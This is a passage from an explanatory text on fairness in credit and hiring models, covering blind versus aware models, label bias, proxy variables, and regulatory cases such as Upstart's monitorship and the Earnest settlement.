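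They began with the economist Gary Becker's profit test. If a lender estimates risk correctly and sets interest rates to match, loans to every group should earn about the same return. If one group's loans earn less, its members got better terms than their risk justified. The researchers measured profit by the annualized internal rate of return, which is the yearly discount rate at which the repayments are worth what the lender paid out. For example, a $1,000 loan repaid with a single payment of $1,080 a year later returns 8%.

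| Borrowers | Return | Share who defaulted | Average interest rate (APR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8.3–8.8% | 10.7% | 19.4% |
| Hispanic | 8.3–8.8% | 12.4% | 20.3% |
| Asian | 8.3–8.8% | 10.6% | 19.1% |
| Black | 7.7% | 13.4% | 20.2% |
| Women | 9.1% | 10.5% | 19.6% |
| Men | 8.3% | 11.8% | 19.7% |

The pricing errors favoured Black borrowers and men. Men defaulted more often than women but paid almost the same interest. Black borrowers defaulted more often than Hispanic borrowers but paid slightly less interest.

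Default rates alone could not have shown this. A lender that accepts every applicant whose risk of default is below 10% applies the same standard to everyone, but if most of one group's borrowers are near 9% and most of another's are near 3%, the groups' default rates will differ greatly. Returns are a better guide because the interest rate is supposed to compensate the lender for risk.

Coots and colleagues checked two innocent explanations for the lower returns. The first was that a cautious lender may accept a lower return from safer borrowers. This platform set higher target returns for riskier loans, but its targets for Black borrowers and men were among the highest, so caution should have made loans to them more profitable. The second was that Black borrowers and men might have been better at shopping around and accepting only good offers. The researchers estimated what the returns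 would have been if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first asked for, and found the same gaps.

That left errors in the risk estimates. Without the platform's scores, the researchers trained their own blind model on the same variables. It was well calibrated for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers but clearly underestimated how often Black borrowers would default. It was also well calibrated for men but slightly overestimated women's risk of default, which gave men an advantage, at least in this model.

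The platform's own model may differ from the reconstruction, but the platform's interest rates provide a check, since they should rise with its model's risk estimates. Among people paying the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men. We would expect this pattern if the platform's model made the same errors as the reconstruction.

An aware model, trained with race and gender as additional inputs, was well calibrated for every group. Its AUC was 66.7%, compared with 66.5% for the blind model, a difference well within the margin of error. A lender that compared only the AUCs would have concluded that race and gender made no difference, because a small error that affects a whole group barely changes the AUC.

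The researchers then simulated what would happen if the platform switched to the aware model, which American law does not allow.

| Applicants | Change in approval rate | Change in average interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Black | −3 points | +0.8 points |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | about +1 point | Almost none |
| Women | +1.5 points | Almost none |
| Men | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |

Removing race and gender made credit cheaper and easier to get for Black applicants but slightly harder to get for women, whom the law also aims to protect.

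### How the audit inferred race

Outside mortgage lending, American lenders may not ask applicants their race, so the platform estimated it using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a method US regulators also use. BISG starts with the racial mix of people who share the borrower's surname and adjusts it for where the borrower lives. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and a neighbourhood is home to three in every 10,000 Black Americans but one in every 10,000 white Americans. The odds that a resident with this surname is Black are then 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. The researchers counted such a borrower as three quarters of a Black borrower and one quarter of a white one. The platform estimated gender from first names.

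Because these are estimates, each group's average includes some people from other groups. Coots and colleagues cite research suggesting that using inferred race can considerably understate racial gaps, so the true gaps may be larger. They got similar results when they assigned each borrower to the single most likely group. The platform could not estimate race for 15% of borrowers or gender for 17%. Because BISG depends partly on address, the aware model may have learned differences between neighbourhoods as well as between races.

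The audit covers one lender and only people who got a loan. If the platform had refused some minority applicants for no reason and treated the rest normally, a comparison of profits would not have revealed it. The simulated approval rates also depend on a model trained on funded loans, so they too are subject to the problem of selective labels.

The researchers can't say why the blind model made these errors. They suggest that the permitted variables may leave out something relevant, such as whether a borrower has friends or relatives who can help in a bad month. Their results fit studies they cite, which found that consumer credit scores underestimate the risk of Black borrowers and that scores for subprime borrowers overestimate the risk of women.

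### When the labels are wrong

The aware model's good calibration is an advantage only if the recorded defaults are accurate. Suppose that in the renting example, both groups really default at 5%, but B's recorded rate is 9% because the lender's staff give A's borrowers more time to pay before marking a loan as bad. The data and both models are unchanged, but the aware model now makes the larger error. It treats B as four points riskier than A, whereas the blind model's averages differ by only 0.7 points. Leaving out the trait removes five sixths of the staff's bias, and the rest remains because renting is correlated with group membership.

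*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) includes a simulation of almost this situation, which Baumann designed with four colleagues. They generated 100,000 imaginary people, half of them women, each with a salary and a neighbourhood that did not depend on sex. True creditworthiness depended only on salary, neighbourhood and chance. In the recorded labels, women's repayment records looked worse than they should have because bank clerks were more lenient with men about deadlines. The researchers trained random forests on two thirds of the data and compared the models' decisions for the rest with the true labels.

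As the clerks' bias increased, the aware model became less accurate and underestimated more women. The blind model removed the bias completely, on every measure of fairness the researchers used. It also did so when they made the clerks strict with low-paid women and lenient with well-paid ones. Most of the methods that adjusted an aware model's cut-offs failed because they relied on the same faulty labels.

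The simulation was favourable to blindness because salary and neighbourhood carried no information about sex. With real data, where other features do carry such information, some of the bias would remain, as it does in the renting example. But Baumann and colleagues also tested other kinds of bias, and blindness did not always help:

| What depends on the group | Effect of removing the trait |
|---|---|
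| The recorded label, but not the true one | Removes the bias |
| The true label, for reasons not in the features | Equalizes acceptance rates, but ignores a real difference in risk |
| A feature that really affects the outcome | Almost none, because the feature already carries the difference |
| The measurement of a feature, but not the quality it should measure | Makes the model less accurate and less fair |

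Suppose a college admission test understates the ability of one group. A model that is given applicants' group membership learns that the same score indicates higher ability when it comes from someone in that group, and corrects for this. Without that input, a model has to treat equal scores as evidence of equal ability.

The first two rows are the hardest to tell apart. In both, women have worse records than men with the same salary and neighbourhood, and nothing in the data shows whether the clerks or the women's finances are responsible.

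### Training with the trait and then neutralizing it

Žliobaitė recommends a compromise for linear models. The company trains the model with the protected trait as an input, so that every permitted feature gets its correct weight. It then replaces the part of the formula that depends on the trait with the same constant for everyone, so it needs the trait only for training.

In an invented example of ten people, a prejudiced society pays a monthly salary of 1,000, plus 100 for each year of education, minus 500 for immigrants. A model trained on this data without immigrant status predicts a salary of 602 plus 128 per year of education. The extra 28 per year is omitted-variable bias, and it works against immigrants because they average 4 years of education, compared with 6.6 for non-immigrants. Žliobaitė's method gives 750 plus 100 per year.

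Žliobaitė warns that deleting the trait is likely to amplify discrimination, but the example supports this only in a limited sense. The blind model exaggerates the effect of education but removes most of the prejudice in the records. The average gap between natives and immigrants is 760 in the records, 333 under the blind model and 260 under Žliobaitė's method.

In the renting example, the method gives renting a weight of zero and assigns everyone a risk of 7%. The table compares the three models' predictions with the true risk, both if the labels are right and if they overstate defaults in B.

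| | True risk if labels are right | True risk if labels are wrong | Aware model | Blind model (average) | Trait replaced by a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 5% | 5% | 5% | 6.7% | 7% |
| Group B | 9% | 5% | 9% | 7.3% | 7% |

If the labels are wrong, the constant is the only option that correctly rates the two groups as equal risks. It overstates everyone's risk by two points, but the lender could fix that by using A's rate as the constant. If the labels are right, the constant is off by two points for each group, slightly more than the blind model.

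### Choosing between a blind and an aware model

Some arguments for blind models don't depend on accuracy. An aware model in the renting example penalizes every member of B for a 9% risk, although 91% of them will repay and none of them can change their group. Many people would object to this even if the 9% were exactly right. A blind model also limits the damage if the labels turn out to be prejudiced, which a company may not discover for years.

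The case for aware models is that a blind model's mistakes harm people. The women in the audit paid too much relative to their risk, and renters in group A would too, because of a feature that doesn't affect whether they repay. Underestimating risk can also do harm, since a borrower who gets a loan and defaults may be worse off than one who was refused.

Whether a model is more accurate with or without the protected trait depends mainly on whether the label means the same thing in both groups. Recruiters' decisions and managers' ratings often don't. A model trained on such labels can copy the prejudice in them directly if it is also given race or sex, so an employer that has only these labels should normally leave the trait out.

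The returns in the audit came from borrowers' actual payments, so staff marking some people's loans as bad sooner than others' can't alone explain the gaps. Collectors could still have pursued some groups harder, but payments are harder to distort than a recruiter's verdict, which gives better reason to trust these labels. On accuracy alone, the audit's evidence favours the model that uses the protected trait.

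A company can check its labels against a second outcome that depends less on judgement. A lender could check whether borrowers from different groups got the same label when they were equally late with equal payments. An employer could have work samples graded by people who don't know the workers' race or sex. If the gap between groups disappears under the second measure, the original labels were probably wrong, and a model given the protected trait would reproduce the error. If the gap remains, a model without the trait is likely to misjudge both groups unless its other inputs account for the gap.

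The features need a similar check. If the same test score or credit history predicts better performance in one group than in another, a model that can't use the protected trait will underestimate the first group, however good the labels are. The predictability test serves a different purpose, which is to show how much of any prejudice in the labels the model could still learn after the trait is deleted.

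All these checks require data on the trait, so a company that removes race and sex from a model's inputs still needs to know, or at least estimate, them for the people it tests the model on. Without such estimates, the audit could not have found that women were paying too much.

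## Deciding which other variables to drop

After removing race and sex from a model's inputs, a company still has to decide which of the dozens or hundreds of other variables to drop. For each one, it needs to know whether the variable predicts the true outcome, how much it reveals about a protected trait, and whether it still predicts the outcome among people who share that trait. The answers often conflict, because a variable can predict the outcome and also reveal a protected trait.

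The table gives three hypothetical examples, each with two groups of 1,000 people. A bad outcome is a default in the first row and dismissal for poor work in the other two. All the labels are correct. The first figure in each pair is for people with the characteristic, and the second is for everyone else.

| Variable | Who has it | Bad outcomes, everyone | Bad outcomes within each group |
|---|---|---|---|
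| Postcode in the north of the city | 20% of A, 60% of B | 8.0% and 6.3% | A: 5% and 5%; B: 9% and 9% |
| Employment gap of a year or more | 10% of men, 40% of women | 12% and 10% | Men: 20% and 10%; women: 10% and 10% |
| Degree from a less selective college | 40% of A, 80% of B | 15% and 10% | A: 15% and 10%; B: 15% and 10% |

All three variables predict the outcome when the groups are combined. But the postcode predicts nothing within either group. It has the same figures as renting in the earlier example, and its whole penalty is omitted-variable bias. Dropping it would remove only the accuracy that came from guessing people's group.

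The employment gap predicts dismissal for men but not for women, perhaps because more of the women were looking after children. A model that isn't given sex as an input has to penalize everyone with a gap, and 400 of those 500 people are women. The college is the hardest variable to decide on because it predicts equally well in both groups, so dropping it would lose information, but keeping it penalizes twice as many people in B as in A.

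### Why a correlation threshold doesn't work

Dropping every variable whose correlation with a protected trait exceeds some limit would be simpler, but any limit would get some of the variables in the table wrong. The correlation is 0.41 for both the postcode and the college, and 0.35 for the employment gap. A limit of 0.4 would remove the college, which is informative, and keep the employment gap, which penalizes women for no reason. No limit could separate the postcode from the college, because their correlations are the same.

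A low correlation doesn't guarantee similar results for each group either. Upstart is an American lending platform whose model uses applicants' education as well as their credit history. In 2020, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center raised concerns that this could harm communities of colour, and the three organizations appointed a law firm, Relman Colfax, as an independent monitor. In its second report, from 2021, Relman Colfax tried to predict borrowers' race from all of Upstart's variables. It measured success by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of a group's members and wrongly includes fewer other people. Guessing in proportion to the size of each group scored 0.434, and the best model scored only 0.495. Yet Upstart's model approved Black applicants at less than 90% of the rate for white applicants.

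### Testing a variable within each group

American lending law treats the use of a "close proxy" for a protected trait much like the use of the trait itself. According to Relman Colfax, people often take the term to mean a variable that predicts the outcome solely or largely because it correlates with the trait. The postcode in the table fits that definition, but the college doesn't.

*Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (Relman Colfax, 2022) describes a test for close proxies. Upstart's variables predicted age much better than race. They raised the F1 score for predicting whether a borrower was 62 or older from 0.062 to more than 0.5, and the year of the borrower's latest degree was among the most predictive. The monitor therefore trained Upstart's model separately on borrowers under 62 and on those 62 or older, each time with and without the variables most predictive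 of age. If those variables had been useful only for separating the two age groups, removing them would have made no difference to these models, but it had a small but statistically significant effect in at least one of them.

The monitor concluded that the variables were not acting solely as proxies for being 62 or older. They could still be proxies for age among people under 62, since a graduation year can distinguish a 25-year-old from a 55-year-old. The test works better for traits with a few distinct categories. It examines the original variables, not the combinations that a complex model may form from them.

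### When dropping a variable makes predictions better

The discussion so far has assumed that the labels are correct. If they are biased, a variable can improve a model's predictions of the label while making it worse at predicting the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that this always happens under a certain condition.

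Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the label, Z the variable in question and X all the other features. One model predicts the label from X alone, and the other uses both X and Z:

ŷ(X) = E[Y′ | X] and ŷ(X, Z) = E[Y′ | X, Z]

Suppose that, among people with the same X, a higher Z goes with a higher label but a worse true outcome, or the reverse. In symbols, E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)] and E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] have opposite signs. Then

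E[(ŷ(X) − Y)²] < E[(ŷ(X, Z) − Y)²]

so the model without Z has a smaller average squared error on the true outcome. This version of the theorem requires Z to enter the prediction in a straight line, as f(X) + cZ. It also holds if Z is unrelated to the true outcome once X is known, provided that Z changes the predictions at all.

The proof looks at how much Z changes each prediction. Call this adjustment D = ŷ(X, Z) − ŷ(X). Among people with the same X, the adjustments average zero, because Z raises some people's scores and lowers others'. Expanding the squares gives

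error with Z − error without Z = E[D²] − 2E[Cov(D, Y | X)]

The first term on the right is never negative, so including Z can reduce the error only through the second. If the adjustments move scores towards the truth, the covariance is positive and may outweigh the first term. If they move scores away from it, the covariance is negative and both terms add to the error.

A hypothetical firm has 200 full-time and 200 part-time employees, and half of each group are good at the job. Managers give a "good" rating to 80% of the good full-time employees and 40% of the other full-time employees. They see less of the part-time staff, and rate only 60% of the good ones and 20% of the others as "good". To choose people for promotion, the firm trains a model to predict next year's rating from last year's rating and working hours. Nobody's ability changes between the two years.

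| Last year's rating | Hours | Employees | Rated good next year | Really good at the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Full-time | 120 | 67% | 67% |
| Good | Part-time | 80 | 50% | 75% |
| Poor | Full-time | 80 | 50% | 25% |
| Poor | Part-time | 120 | 33% | 33% |

Among employees who got the same rating last year, those who work part-time are more likely to be good at the job, because they had to meet a harsher standard to get that rating. They are still less likely to get a good rating next year. Part-time work is therefore correlated positively with being good at the job but negatively with next year's rating, so the firm should drop working hours as a variable.

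If the firm keeps working hours in the model, part-time employees with a good rating and full-time employees with a poor one both get a score of 50%, although three quarters of the first group are good at the job and only a quarter of the second are. If the firm promotes the 120 employees with the highest scores, all of them will be full-time and 80 will be good at the job. Without working hours, all 200 employees with a good rating get a score of 60%. Promoting 120 of them at random would yield about 84 who are good at the job, and about 48 of the 120 would be part-time. But the model with working hours predicts the ratings better, so a firm that tests the models only against ratings would choose the wrong one.

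The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the same equation shows that a variable can make predictions of the true outcome worse even if both correlations have the same sign. Suppose people with an employment gap get good ratings 10 percentage points less often than otherwise similar people, whatever their other features. Including the gap improves predictions of the true outcome only if the real difference in performance is more than five points. If the real difference is four points, the model penalizes the gap so heavily that its predictions would be more accurate without that variable.

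Fewer variables are not always better. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also show that adding information generally improves predictions if the labels differ from the true outcome only by independent random noise.

### Arrests and health care

The theorem's original example is crime prediction. American courts use models trained on arrests, but an arrest also depends on where the police patrol. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person probably committed fewer offences, and so may be less likely to offend again, but is more likely to be arrested again.

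Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used 25,918 felony arrests in one large American county to compare two models that predict future arrests. Both models used age and past arrests, and one also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Nobody knows who went on to offend, so the researchers simulated it under a range of assumptions. The model without the district was better when people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to offend than others with the same age and record, while the model with the district was better when they were sufficiently more likely to. Researchers can't tell from the real arrest data which assumption is right.

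In health care, the researchers could check the result against something closer to the true outcome. They used a synthetic version of the hospital data from the study by Obermeyer and colleagues and trained two models to predict patients' future costs. One used 150 variables, including past costs and demographics, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. However many places the extra-care programme had, the smaller model enrolled more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. It also enrolled more Black patients.

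An employer that has only manager ratings is in the same position as the courts. It can calculate how a variable correlates with the ratings but must assume how that variable correlates with performance. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome for a small sample, or checking whether the decision holds under different plausible assumptions. The sample may still need to be fairly large. In the example above, detecting the difference between 67% and 75% with reasonable confidence would take work samples from about 460 people in each group, more than the firm employs in total.

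### Evolv and distance from work

Barocas and Selbst reported that Evolv stopped using distance from work to predict who would quit, while other companies kept using it. Both choices are defensible. A long commute probably makes people of any race more likely to quit. If so, distance is like the college in the table and is not a close proxy for race. Dropping it would then make the model less accurate, but would stop it from penalizing people for living in neighbourhoods that segregation has put far from employers.

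Evolv also found that people hired through a referral from an existing employee stayed 10% longer than others but performed about equally well. If the label is length of stay but the employer wants good performance, a referral raises the label but not the true outcome. If this also holds among people whose other features are the same, the theorem supports dropping the referral variable. Referrals can also reveal race, since people tend to recommend friends and relatives.

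### Earnest and college default rates

In July 2025, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025). One issue was a variable called the cohort default rate, the average rate at which a college's students default on their loans, which the federal Department of Education publishes. Regulators had been concerned about this variable before. A review by Senator Warren's office cites a 2012 report in which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau examined private student lenders' use of it.

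*Assurance of Discontinuance*, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's settlement with Earnest, describes how the lender's model for refinancing student loans used the default rate of an applicant's college. People at Earnest chose the model's variables and weights according to what they thought would predict default. The college's default rate produced a subscore that counted towards the applicant's total, and applicants with higher totals got better interest rates. Earnest used the variable until 13 September 2017. The state alleged that the variable penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, and that Earnest had no firm procedure for checking whether its chosen variables predicted default.

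A college's default rate may predict default within each racial group, but a lender has to test it to find out. The state alleged that Earnest never tested its models or this variable for disparate impact.

The state's other allegations concerned the underwriters who reviewed applications. Until 2018, they could override the model's decisions and prices, although written policy required a senior officer or committee to approve exceptions. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no instructions on how to balance them. An underwriter could, for instance, give a discount to someone who worked at a top law firm. Some applicants in similar financial circumstances got different results, and in internal messages staff discussed individual underwriters' biases.

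According to the state, Earnest later designed a model for new student loans at least partly to replicate these decisions. If so, dropping the default rate from the inputs would not have been enough to remove the penalty. Applicants from colleges with high default rates would have worse labels because of the old subscore, and a model trained on those labels could still penalize them through any other variable that identified the college.

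Earnest denied the allegations and said it was settling to avoid the uncertainty of litigation. It agreed not to use the default rate or a college's rank in any current or future model, and to test its models every year. The settlement is evidence of what a regulator objects to, but it doesn't show how much the variable affected approvals or how well it predicted default.

Upstart kept using information about colleges but changed how it grouped them. According to the monitor's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (Relman Colfax, 2024), the company had grouped colleges by their students' average admission-test scores. It switched to graduates' average income and adjusted the figures so that minority-serving colleges and other colleges had the same average. A minority-serving college whose graduates earn 10% more than the average for such colleges then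 counts as 10% above the overall average.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Judging variables one at a time can miss the best option, because dropping two together may have a different effect from dropping either alone. Developers can instead train many models with different sets of variables, then compare their accuracy and selection ratios on data kept out of training. Companies have a legal reason to do this in the United States, where a model with a disparate impact can be unlawful if a less discriminatory one would meet the same business need. The comparison uses data on applicants' race and sex, but the finished model doesn't receive that data.

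Even 30 variables can form more than a billion sets, so nobody can try them all. Relman Colfax, Upstart's monitor, used an optimization program to search for promising sets and varied the training settings. The monitor ruled out any alternative that would create a substantial new disparity for another protected group. It measured accuracy with Upstart's own error score, which covers both default and early repayment. The existing model's average score had a standard error of 10 points, so the monitor accepted alternatives that scored up to 10 points worse.

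Most of the models failed because they were too inaccurate or did not improve the selection ratios. The monitor focused on two of the rest:

| Compared with the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Selection ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher, and at least 0.90 |
| Applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

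Model 2 was as good as the existing model at identifying borrowers who would default. The monitor would probably have recommended it, but Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was complete. The profit estimates assume the existing model's predictions are exactly right, so they probably make both alternatives look worse than they are.

Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations but rejected the 10-point allowance. It tests two models on the same portions of data and looks at the difference between them. If an alternative is five points worse on every portion, Upstart counts it as less accurate, whereas the monitor would count it as within the existing model's normal range. Upstart's method is the better way to tell which model is more accurate, because a difficult portion of data raises both models' errors and the effect cancels out. But it doesn't show whether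 a difference is large enough to matter. The existing model was also built to minimize this error, so alternatives usually score worse on it. Relman Colfax warned that lenders who insist on equal accuracy would rarely if ever adopt a less discriminatory model. The two sides never agreed. According to a joint statement published by Upstart, the company offered its own alternative, which it said could substantially reduce the disparities, but the monitor did not validate this.

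### Whether the gains last

A model that looks fairer in testing may not stay that way. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows that a good result on existing data can mean little. For example, a rule that accepts everyone in the old records who repaid and everyone who has applied since is perfectly accurate on the first dataset and has no disparity on the second, but no lender could use it. Real searches can produce a milder form of this problem. If 100 models all have a true selection ratio of 0.80, and each measured ratio has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of them will appear to have a ratio of about 0.85. That gain will disappear when the company uses the model on new applicants.

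A company can guard against this by holding back another set of data and using it only once, to test the model it has chosen. Laufer and colleagues generated alternative models at random and found that this could reduce disparities even on data outside the training set, in some cases with no loss of accuracy.

The loss of accuracy may also change on new data. The Upstart monitor trained two models on loans made before December 2018, one designed to reduce the disparity for Black borrowers. On other loans from the same period, the fairer model's error score was 8.9 points worse. On loans from the first quarter of 2019, it was only 0.4 points worse, and it was better on two of the five portions of data. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the monitor had used data up to early 2021, including the loans in the test, to choose which variables to remove.

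Critics also object that a search could go on forever, since the next model might always be fairer. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping when the expected gain from one more model is worth less than the cost of training it. If training costs $500 and the company values a one-point reduction in the gap between groups at $50,000, it should stop once it expects the next model to reduce the gap by less than 0.01 points. The paper's method uses the models trained so far to calculate an upper limit on that expected gain, and the company could show this limit to a court.

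In tests on credit and housing data, about 60 models were enough. After that, each new model improved the result by only hundredths of a percent, and in several cases the gains were tiny after fewer than 10 models. These models all came from repeating the same randomized training procedure, so a company that reaches this point may still gain by changing the variables or the target. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) also recommends comparing different types of model, and uses mortgage lending as its example.

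### Proxies chosen on purpose

Some companies might choose a proxy because it discriminates. Fagan's *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* describes a lending model that ignores race but rejects people who went to a particular high school, and a promotion model that ignores sex but penalizes employees who take more paternity leave. If the labels are sound and the high school predicts nothing among applicants of the same race, testing within each group would expose it as a proxy for race. A more careful company could pass that test by picking a variable that predicts default slightly and race strongly. A search for alternatives could still show that dropping the variable hardly affects accuracy and greatly reduces the disparity. That would be a good reason to drop it even if nobody could prove why the company chose it.

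## Rewriting the inputs so they reveal less about group membership

Dropping a variable such as an applicant's college deprives a lender of information about default, and it can widen the gap between groups if the variable worked in combination with another. In a simulation in *Repairing without Retraining* (2019), two features together revealed a person's group, and deleting one of them raised the paper's measure of discrimination from 14.0% to 24.8%. Replacing one group's feature values with new ones chosen to remove the disparity reduced the measure to zero.

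Researchers have proposed several ways to keep the useful information in a variable while removing what it reveals about a protected trait. Some work on columns of numbers, and others work on documents such as resumes and letters.

### Averaging out the trait

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a way to keep contentious variables such as postcodes without letting them stand in for race. As in Žliobaitė's method, the company trains its model with the protected trait as an input. To score an applicant, it calculates one prediction for each group, as if the applicant belonged to it, and averages them according to the groups' sizes:

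score(x) = Σ (share of group g) × prediction(x, g)

Applicants with the same permitted features therefore get the same score. In a linear model, the two methods are equivalent.

In the women's club example, where the managers hired 80% of qualified men and 50% of qualified women, a logistic regression that receives sex as an input gives the club a weight of zero. Half the applicants are men, so averaging the predictions over sex gives every qualified applicant a score of 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%, whether or not they list the club. In the variant where the managers dislike the club itself, they hire 35% of qualified women who list it and 60% of qualified women who don't. Averaging over sex then gives qualified applicants 47% with the club and 70% without it, because the method removes the effect of sex but not the effect of the club.

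In *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (2024), Tenev, an economist at a US bank regulator, tested averaging on 2.07 million American mortgage applications from 2018. He randomly changed approvals of Hispanic applicants to denials until their denial rate doubled. He then trained models on the altered decisions using XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and set each model's cut-off to deny about 7.2% of all applicants, the same share as in the altered decisions.

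| | Hispanic applicants denied | Others denied | AUC on the original decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original decisions | 9.5% | 6.2% | |
| Altered decisions | 19.3% | 6.2% | |
| Model without ethnicity | 17.3% | 6.4% | 78.4% |
| Averaged over ethnicity | 13.5% | 6.7% | 78.5% |
| More favourable of the two predictions | 13.6% | 6.7% | 78.5% |
| Penalty for correlation with ethnicity | 10.9% | 6.9% | 70.4% |

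Leaving out ethnicity removed only two of the roughly ten percentage points that Tenev had added to the Hispanic denial rate, while averaging removed nearly six. Averaging could hardly have removed all ten, because the models had to deny 7.2% of applicants overall and the original decisions denied only 6.5%.

Averaging works less well when one group is small, because the average stays close to the larger group's rate. Among applicants whose debts were very large compared with their income, lenders originally denied 75% of Hispanic applicants and 80% of others. Hispanic applicants made up only 7.2% of the sample, so the average is 79.6%. Tenev therefore proposed using whichever group's prediction is more favourable, which here is 75%.

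Tenev also simulated prejudice against neighbourhoods by changing approvals to denials in the areas with the most Hispanic residents. Taking the more favourable prediction now left about two thirds of the added denials of Hispanic applicants in place, because applicants of every ethnicity did badly in those areas. Averaging over counties as well as ethnicity worked much better, but it also discarded whatever the county legitimately predicted. Tenev knew to include counties because he had created the bias himself. A bank that didn't know its loan officers had avoided certain neighbourhoods might average over ethnicity alone.

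Another difficulty is that the model may not give the trait a reliable weight. Gillis (2024), in *Orthogonalizing Inputs*, predicted loan defaults with a lasso, a type of regression that simplifies a model by setting many of its weights to zero. If race and postcode carry nearly the same information, a lasso may keep only one of them. Averaging can remove the penalty if the lasso keeps race, but if it keeps the postcode, race has no weight to average out and the penalty stays on the postcode. On American mortgage data and German credit data, Gillis found that the weights on protected traits varied from model to model, and that the disparities varied with them. An earlier summary of the research, *Challenges to eliminating protected characteristics from credit decisions* (2021), reports that even a little noise changed which variables the lasso selected.

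A company can check for this by retraining the model on random subsets of its records and comparing the averaged scores. If an applicant's score depends heavily on the subset, the company can't be confident that averaging has removed the proxy effect.

### Making the features independent of the trait

Gillis uses "orthogonalizing" for a version of the method above, but Isley and colleagues use it for changing the features themselves. In the simplest version, the company calculates each group's average for a feature and subtracts it from the value for every member of that group. The new value is how far each person is above or below their group's average, which is uncorrelated with group membership. Combinations of features may still reveal the group, so a related technique, adversarial debiasing, trains a second model to predict group membership and keeps adjusting the features until that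 model fails.

If the rewritten features reveal nothing about the trait, any decision based only on them is also independent of it. On average, women's share of the people accepted will then equal their share of the applicants, however well qualified they are. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for 100 places, and 40 of the men and 60 of the women are qualified. On average, each sex will get 50 places, and at least ten qualified women will lose places to unqualified men.

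Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, aim to remove only the differences between people of different races who have the same true outcome. Applied to sex in this example, their approach would make qualified men and qualified women look alike without hiding that more of the women are qualified. This is difficult because a company has to know, or estimate, the true outcome. Arnold and colleagues developed their method for bail decisions, where courts observe misconduct only among the defendants they release, so they also had to deal with selective labels.

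### The hair-length objection

Many methods use the protected trait during training to bring the groups' selection rates closer together, but produce a model that doesn't take the trait as an input. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) argue in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that such a model can still treat people according to their group by using features that correlate with it.

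Researchers simulated 2,000 applicants to a firm that had always hired on work experience alone. The women averaged five years of experience and the men 11, and the women had longer hair. An ordinary model trained on the records ignored hair, matched 96% of the firm's decisions and hired women at 26% of the men's rate. The researchers then applied a published method that limits the correlation between a model's decisions and sex. The new model hired women at 105% of the men's rate, but did so by rewarding long hair. It now rejected several women with at least 12 years of experience because their hair was short, while hiring some long-haired men with less experience. It matched 74% of the firm's decisions.

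No employer would knowingly measure hair, so Lipton and colleagues repeated the test with about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women were admitted at nearly equal rates, so the researchers created a disparity by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other features, such as country and research interests, predicted sex only weakly, with an AUC of 59%. In the half of the data kept for testing, the method changed 43 applicants from "admit" to "reject", including five women whose features were more typical of male applicants.

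The researchers instead set a separate cut-off for each sex. If a university has decided how many men and how many women to admit, the most accurate choice is to take the people with the highest estimated chances in each group. A model that can't use sex will either pick the same people or replace some of them with weaker candidates. In the admissions test, the published method raised the ratio of women's to men's admission rates from 71.4% to at most 77.6%. Separate cut-offs raised it to 78.3% with the same accuracy, and to about 100% with a further loss of accuracy of less than 1%.

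If the other features reveal sex completely, a powerful enough model can infer it and apply separate cut-offs for men and women, even when sex is not an input. Subtracting group averages does much the same thing more openly. In the hair example, subtracting five years from every woman's experience and 11 from every man's amounts to requiring six more years from men.

Yang and Dobbie (2020) give the clearest reply in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*. They propose two statistical corrections that remove both the direct effect of race and its effect through proxies, and argue that neither treats people differently because of their group. Isley and colleagues class this work with Pope and Sydnor's averaging, which avoids the hair problem. If the model receives sex during training, hair length gets a weight close to zero because it never affected who was hired. Averaging over sex doesn't change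 that weight, so the experienced women with short hair keep their offers. But the firm would still hire women at roughly a quarter of the men's rate, because the gap in experience remains. Averaging therefore answers the objection only for a company that wants to remove proxy effects, not for one that wants equal selection rates.

Cofone defends a different approach, which is to change the training data to resemble a fairer society, or in his words "to lie to the machine". He argues that this isn't disparate treatment because the finished model treats every applicant the same way. That may be a good legal argument, but the model that rewarded long hair also applied one formula to everybody, so treating applicants the same way doesn't guarantee a fair result.

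Tenev's results also fit the objection. The last model in his table, which was trained with a penalty for any correlation between its predictions and ethnicity, had the smallest gap between the groups and by far the lowest AUC.

### Removing signs of sex from documents

A resume has no column for sex that a company could average over or adjust. To use documents in a model, companies often convert each one into an embedding, a list of numbers computed by a language model. Texts with similar content get similar numbers. Isley and colleagues studied two ways of altering documents before converting them into embeddings.

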